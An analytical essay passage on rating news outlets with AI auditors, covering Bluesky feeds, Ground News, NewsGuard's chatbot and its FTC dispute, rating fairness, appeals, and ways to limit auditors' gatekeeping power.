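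Feeds that users select are a compromise, and Bluesky is the main place to study them. Anyone can build a feed there from all the posts on the network, and thousands exist. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed for academic papers, notes that researchers can run experiments on such feeds without the company's help, but that Bluesky's users may not be typical of people elsewhere.

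A feed that users have chosen can still treat sources unfairly. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 64,853 cases in which several accounts had posted identical text, across 250 Bluesky feeds. In a third of the cases, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Accounts that a feed had never shown before tended to rank lower than familiar accounts that posted the same text. Anyone building a feed on source audits would need to check for the same problem, because new outlets would not have been audited yet.

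### Ground News

Ground News, a commercial news site and app, already shows source ratings to a large audience. *The Business of Balance* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how it works. The company gathers articles from more than 40,000 outlets, groups those about the same event, and publishes about 30,000 AI-written summaries a day. Each story has a chart showing the share of coverage from left, centre and right outlets. For a story about Florida ending school vaccine mandates, the site listed 69 articles, with 55% from centre outlets, 37% from the left and 5% from the right.

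Ground News takes its ratings of outlets from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. Only paying subscribers can see its "factuality" scores, so most readers learn which way an outlet leans but not how accurate it is. The Columbia Journalism Review objects that how much an article differs from other coverage doesn't show how accurate it is.

The bias labels may mislead people about accuracy. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 21 political headlines to 1,000 people. Each person saw either Ground News's labels, the same labels reversed, ChatGPT's assessments, or no labels. Ground News's labels led people to rate headlines as more accurate, although the labels described only political lean. People gave the labels less weight when a headline went against their own politics. ChatGPT's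 assessments raised or lowered the ratings depending on its verdict. The experiment didn't test whether any of the labels made people's judgements more correct.

Some people do want this kind of product. Ground News's site had just under eight million visits in July 2025, and its app reached first place among free news apps in Apple's App Store that spring. But one person can make many visits, and those who seek out such an app are probably already careful about their sources. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, doubts that they are. She told CJR that people who ask for unbiased news really want "news consistent with my own biases".

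There is little evidence about how Ground News affects its readers. In 2024, the political scientist Curtis Bram surveyed more than 1,200 subscribers before and after they read four stories from the site's "Blindspot" feed, which collects stories that one political side has largely ignored. Three of the stories didn't change their opinions. The fourth, about the Biden administration limiting the entry of Cuban refugees, made Republican subscribers more supportive of admitting refugees.

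## Whether the auditor becomes a new gatekeeper

A gatekeeper's decisions determine which sources reach an audience. An auditor that only publishes reports is a weak gatekeeper because readers can ignore them. NewsGuard's browser labels had no detectable average effect on what people read. An auditor gains power when a company between outlets and readers acts on its ratings, for example by demoting an outlet in a feed, leaving it out of a chatbot's answers or withholding advertising from it.

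The worry about a new gatekeeper rests on four premises:

1. A few auditors will dominate.
2. Their ratings will decide which outlets get readers or income.
3. The ratings depend on judgements that reasonable people dispute.
4. Outlets cannot effectively appeal.

Recommendation systems optimised for engagement already act as gatekeepers. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithmic feed showed less than half as many posts from news outlets as its chronological one. An outlet that loses readers this way has no rating to dispute and no standard of accuracy to meet, so an auditor that gives reasons could be an improvement. But a platform can add audits to its engagement ranking, and an outlet would then have to do well on both. A low reliability rating also damages an outlet's reputation, while the public never sees its engagement scores.

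### Whether a few auditors would dominate

Sharing the cost of audits among users favours auditors with many users. At $80 an audit, auditing 36,000 outlets costs about $2.9 million. That is 29 cents per user for an auditor with 10 million users and $29 per user for a newcomer with 100,000.

Reputation adds to this advantage. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, a list of ways to prepare for advanced AI, points out that trust takes a long time to build, so an institution that fills a niche first may have a "semi-permanent advantage" over later ones. A competitor could copy an auditor's software quickly, but not ten years of ratings that people have been able to check. Finnveden concludes that anyone who wants a trustworthy institution to exist later should start it soon. Forethought also thinks it could be a mistake for people who worry about lock-in to hold back, because some tool will get the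 first-mover advantage anyway. But any founder could use this argument to justify going first, since founders are likely to believe that their own auditor deserves the advantage.

One auditor may not dominate, because NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media all rate US outlets already, and AI should make it easier to start another. Forethought expects automation to make computing power the main constraint instead of editorial judgement and expertise. More organisations, including irresponsible ones, can get computing power, so Forethought sees this shift partly as a danger.

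A choice of many products does not guarantee many independent judgements. If five chatbots license the same ratings, one low rating can remove an outlet from all five. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article on the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, reports that NewsGuard has offered its data to AI companies in machine-readable form since February 2023.

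AI search engines also choose sources for their users, and so far they do not all choose the same few. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, many of them based on terms that were trending in the US in July and August 2025.

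| Average per query | AI search engines | Google and Bing, first page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Different sites | 3.4 | 7.3 |

Each AI answer cited fewer sites than Google or Bing did, but across all queries the AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers. A user of one AI engine therefore sees a narrow selection, although the engines together draw on a wide range. The AI engines' sources were no more credible than those of ordinary search.

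The engines also differed from one another. ChatGPT was more likely than Google or Bing to cite Reuters and the Associated Press, while 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Compared with ordinary search, the AI engines tended to cite pages that were better organised and easier to read. This is only a correlation, but if page structure does affect which sites are cited, a careful newspaper with a poorly organised website could lose readers for a reason unrelated to its reporting.

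### NewsGuard AI

NewsGuard's ratings determine which sources users see in its chatbot, NewsGuard AI. The company launched the chatbot in June 2026 and extended it to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK in September. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard has evaluated more than 36,000 sites since 2018 and that about 12,000 of them meet the chatbot's standard. The chatbot therefore leaves out about two-thirds of the sites NewsGuard has rated.

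NewsGuard gives three grounds for exclusion, any one of which is enough:

- The source promotes provably false claims.
- A hostile foreign adversary operates it and spreads propaganda.
- It scores less than 60 out of 100 on NewsGuard's nine criteria.

NewsGuard calls the result "a big tent". It admits conservative and liberal publishers with strong views, single-author newsletters, think tanks, hospitals and government websites, as long as they don't repeatedly promote false claims. Still, someone has to decide which countries are hostile, and that decision may change with a government's foreign policy. The threshold is also sharp, since an outlet with 59 points is excluded while one with 60 can appear in any answer.

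Exclusion can also cost an outlet money, because NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers its chatbot cites, though it hasn't disclosed how much it pays per citation. European partners that help market the service, such as the French newspaper Ouest-France, get half of the subscription revenue from readers they introduce, or €4 of the €8 monthly price. NewsGuard therefore has business ties to some of the outlets it rates. A good background check on a newspaper would mention similar ties to companies it covered.

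For now, NewsGuard AI is one chatbot among many, and nobody has to use it. Similarly, a newspaper can choose whom to quote without becoming a gatekeeper for the whole country. The concern would be much greater if the largest AI companies adopted the same list.

### Advertising and the Federal Trade Commission

So far, ratings have probably influenced advertising more than what people read. Software places many online advertisements, so advertisers may not know where theirs appear. According to NewsGuard (2026), the insurer Geico was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Russian government site. Ratings help companies avoid such mistakes.

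Suppose an outlet earns $1 million a year from advertising, including $100,000 through each of six agencies. If one agency drops the outlet because of a poor rating, the outlet loses $100,000, but if all six apply the same standard, it loses $600,000.

In a complaint filed in April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, alleged that the largest advertising agencies had colluded since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that websites that fell below it for publishing "misinformation" risked losing all advertising. The complaint also alleges that NewsGuard and another rating organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, used the misinformation label to cut off funding for disfavoured political views. The advertising agencies settled, so no court has tested these claims at trial.

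NewsGuard's own dispute with the FTC began earlier.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records from 2018 onwards |
| September 2025 | The FTC lets the agency Omnicom buy its rival IPG, with limits on how the merged company uses ratings |
| 6 February 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC |
| March 2026 | The FTC rejects NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand |
| 15 April 2026 | The FTC files settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu |
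| 16 April 2026 | The FTC drops its demand for records |
| Soon afterwards | A judge denies NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and NewsGuard appeals |
| 6 October 2026 | The appeals court hears the case |

NewsGuard argues that the FTC is violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its ratings of conservative outlets. In November 2024, before becoming the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and says its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

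In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson gives the FTC's reply and denies that the agency singled NewsGuard out. The demand was one of 17 still outstanding in a broad investigation of advertising boycotts, and several recipients had not published ratings like NewsGuard's. Ferguson adds that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published.

The settlements have had a more lasting effect than the demand. Under the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), WPP's media-buying business may not use lists or ratings that sort US outlets by "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or by someone else's journalistic standards. It may use them if an advertiser expressly asks, but it may not offer one client's list to another. The order lasts ten years, and WPP did not admit wrongdoing.

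The FTC's first version of the Omnicom condition covered only political or ideological viewpoints. The final version added judgements about accuracy and journalistic standards, as MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* describes. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) blames the change on a complaint by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating.

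NewsGuard (2026) calls the condition an "unprecedented speech-based blacklist". The FTC (2025) stresses that individual advertisers remain free to choose, and they can still ask an agency to use NewsGuard's ratings. But an agency can no longer apply the ratings to all its clients by default, and default use is probably worth much more to a rating company than use on request. According to the FTC, a later order against the agency Havas means that all of the "Big Six" agencies now face such limits.

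When the FTC dropped its demand for records, it told the court that the April settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard", according to the filing quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The statement makes it less likely that the effect on NewsGuard was incidental, though it doesn't prove retaliation.

The district judge refused the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm. By the time of that hearing, the demand was no longer in effect, the limits on the agencies were in force, and no court had decided whether the FTC had retaliated. Mondaq reports that Media Matters, a media watchdog that received a similar demand, had won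 an injunction and then a settlement in which the FTC promised not to issue a comparable demand.

The dispute supports the premise that ratings can affect income when large buyers share them. It also shows that one possible remedy, letting officials limit which accuracy standards agencies use by default, would give the government part of the gatekeeping role. A government that disliked an AI auditor's findings could pressure the auditor's customers in the same way.

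### Whether the ratings are fair

The Washington Free Beacon's main example against NewsGuard is that it rates China Daily, which the Chinese state controls, as more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. The Free Beacon also notes that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. Critics say the ratings have a political slant, and that AI companies could spread it much further by training models on them.

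China Daily's higher score shows a weakness in using a single number. A propaganda outlet can earn points for practices such as labelling its advertisements, even if it isn't independent of its government. The rule against hostile foreign adversaries would probably keep China Daily out of NewsGuard AI at any score, but an AI company that used only the scores would not have that safeguard.

The Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that campaigns against what it considers media bias, makes the broader charge of an anti-conservative agenda. Its evidence is a study, described in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026), that found overlap between the outlets in the daily top 20 stories on Apple News and Google News and those that Ad Fontes and NewsGuard consider highly reliable. The study covered only outlets among the 50 most popular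 news sites in the US. But overlap would also occur if Apple and Google preferred careful outlets, and it doesn't show that either company uses the ratings. A better test would check whether they feature right-leaning outlets less often than left-leaning ones with the same rating and a similar audience.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets on both the left and the right have criticised or sued it over low ratings. Its petition to the FTC notes that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These pairs show that some conservative outlets score above some liberal ones. But NewsGuard and its critics each choose pairs that suit them, and neither set measures error asymmetry. Measuring it would require random samples of claims from outlets on the left and the right.

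Independent research shows that NewsGuard's ratings are broadly in line with those of other experts. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly with one another. The raters could still share a bias, but NewsGuard's general ordering of outlets reflects more than the opinion of its two founders.

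A high correlation still leaves room for many disputes about individual outlets. Suppose two raters' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.81, the figure cited earlier for NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and each rater passes the better half of all outlets. The share on which they disagree is

arccos(correlation) ÷ 180° = 35.9° ÷ 180° = 20%

The raters would disagree about one outlet in five, or 7,200 out of 36,000. Most of these outlets would score near the middle, where passing or failing depends most on the rater. This is a rough estimate because real scores don't follow a neat bell curve. Still, it explains how researchers can call the raters consistent while thousands of outlets have reason to complain.

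### Whether an outlet can appeal

NewsGuard contacts an outlet's owners before it publishes a rating and explains its reasons in writing. This gives the outlet specific points to answer, which is more than most outlets get from feeds that rank their stories, but NewsGuard also decides whether the answers are good enough.

Outlets will find a rating hard to challenge in court if the law treats it as opinion. FIRE (2026), the free speech organisation that represents NewsGuard, calls the company's ratings "quintessential journalistic activity". If the courts agree, NewsGuard's protection from the government will also make it harder for outlets to sue.

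In the EU, an outlet may have a claim against a platform that uses the rating. The Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons when they demote content for breaking their rules. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and they can't leave those decisions to software alone. These rules would not require the auditor to correct its rating, so the outlet might have to complain to each platform that uses the rating.

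Marchal and colleagues at Google argue that people should trust an AI agent that deals in knowledge only if it is demonstrably competent, behaves with intellectual honesty and makes falsifiable claims. The last requirement matters most for appeals, because an editor can challenge a specific finding but can do little about a mark of 3 out of 10 for "responsibility". Marchal and colleagues also warn that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete. This would happen on a small scale if an auditor answered complaints with another automated audit.

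AI makes rating outlets cheaper than hearing their appeals. Suppose 5% of rated outlets dispute their rating each year, and each dispute takes a person one day. With 36,000 outlets, that is 1,800 days of work, or about eight full-time staff. An AI auditor that rated a million sites would need more than 220 staff. It could charge for appeals, but a small local newspaper might not be able to pay. It would cost less to suspend any penalty as soon as an outlet produces a document that contradicts a finding, and to review the most serious cases first. Dishonest outlets would abuse this rule by submitting forged or irrelevant documents.

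### Open methods, outside audits and competition

Publishing the method helps outsiders find mistakes. NewsGuard already publishes its nine criteria, but much of the dispute is about how its staff apply them. An AI auditor could also release its instructions, the model version and a log of each search, so that others could repeat the audit. But sources could use the same information to cheat, and a company that sells ratings can't give everything away without finding other income.

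Finnveden suggests getting people to agree on a method before they know which side its results will favour. For example, conservatives and liberals could agree on how an auditor will count false claims before seeing the results for Fox News and MSNBC. Both sides would then find it harder to reject the method just because of the results. The approach is less useful for famous outlets, because each side already has a good idea of how they would score.

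An independent group could test the auditor by drawing a random sample of its ratings, checking the evidence behind them and running swap tests that change only the outlet's name. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money concentrate on such public evaluation, since it may cost less than building a rival tool. If the auditor pays for the evaluation, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. They also need access to the ratings, and the auditor might prefer to choose which ones they see.

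Competing auditors give an outlet a second opinion, but the effect depends on how a platform combines their ratings. Suppose three auditors each fail 10% of reliable outlets and pass 10% of unreliable ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Platform's rule | Reliable outlets shut out | Unreliable outlets let in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor must pass the outlet | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two must pass it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
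| All three must pass it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three auditors to agree would shut out more than a quarter of the reliable outlets. A majority rule is much better for both groups. The improvement shrinks if the auditors share a model and so make the same mistakes. Competition can also reward lenient auditors if outlets may choose which auditor's rating to display.

### Approval across political divides

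X's Community Notes offers a way to prevent one political side from controlling the result. The software behind it predicts how a person will rate a note roughly as follows:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates these quantities from past ratings. If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the software attributes their approval mostly to the note's slant, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X shows the note only if that score is high enough.

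An auditor could apply the same idea to its findings or to whole outlets. Suppose 70 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning people vote on whether two outlets are reliable.

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Share of all votes | Average of the two sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| Outlet B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Outlet A wins the ordinary vote because more left-leaning people took part. When both sides have equal weight, Outlet B wins, and neither side can get its favourite approved just by recruiting more voters.

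However, this measures acceptance directly and accuracy only indirectly. Outlet A's approval on the right might be low because it published a true story about a politician the right supports. Scoring the outlet by approval across the divide would then penalize it for good reporting. A small local newspaper may also have too few raters on one side, and votes take time to collect. The method is probably better suited to specific findings than to whole outlets, since people who dislike a newspaper may still accept that a court record shows who owns it.

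### User choice and partisan bubbles

Letting readers choose the criteria reduces the auditor's power. One reader may care most about accuracy and another about independence from owners and advertisers, so they can rank sources differently using the same evidence without either being wrong. Suppose a newspaper scores 95 for accuracy and 40 for independence, and a magazine scores 80 and 90. The newspaper comes first by 84 to 82 if accuracy gets 80% of the weight, but the magazine comes first by 85 to 67.5 if the two criteria are weighted equally.

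But a reader can also adjust the weights until a favourite outlet comes first, or choose an auditor that already puts it there. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checking chatbot whose sources shared their political leaning. If each group's auditor then removes the other side's outlets from the feed, readers end up in partisan bubbles again. These may be harder to leave than those that engagement ranking creates, because readers now have a seemingly independent reason to distrust outlets outside the bubble.

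Finnveden describes how this gatekeeping could become permanent. Some people may ask their AI assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they find reprehensible, even though some of those views may be correct. The assistant would then filter out the evidence that could change their minds. Communities could also press their members to use such a filter, so using it might not be a free choice even if it looks like one.

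A service can limit this by letting readers change how much each criterion matters but not what the auditor found. A reader could ignore ownership, for example, but could not mark a false claim as true or hide a correction. The service could also show how an outlet ranks under the settings that readers with different politics use. The auditor would still control the findings, so readers would need a way to challenge them. People could also move to a service without these limits.
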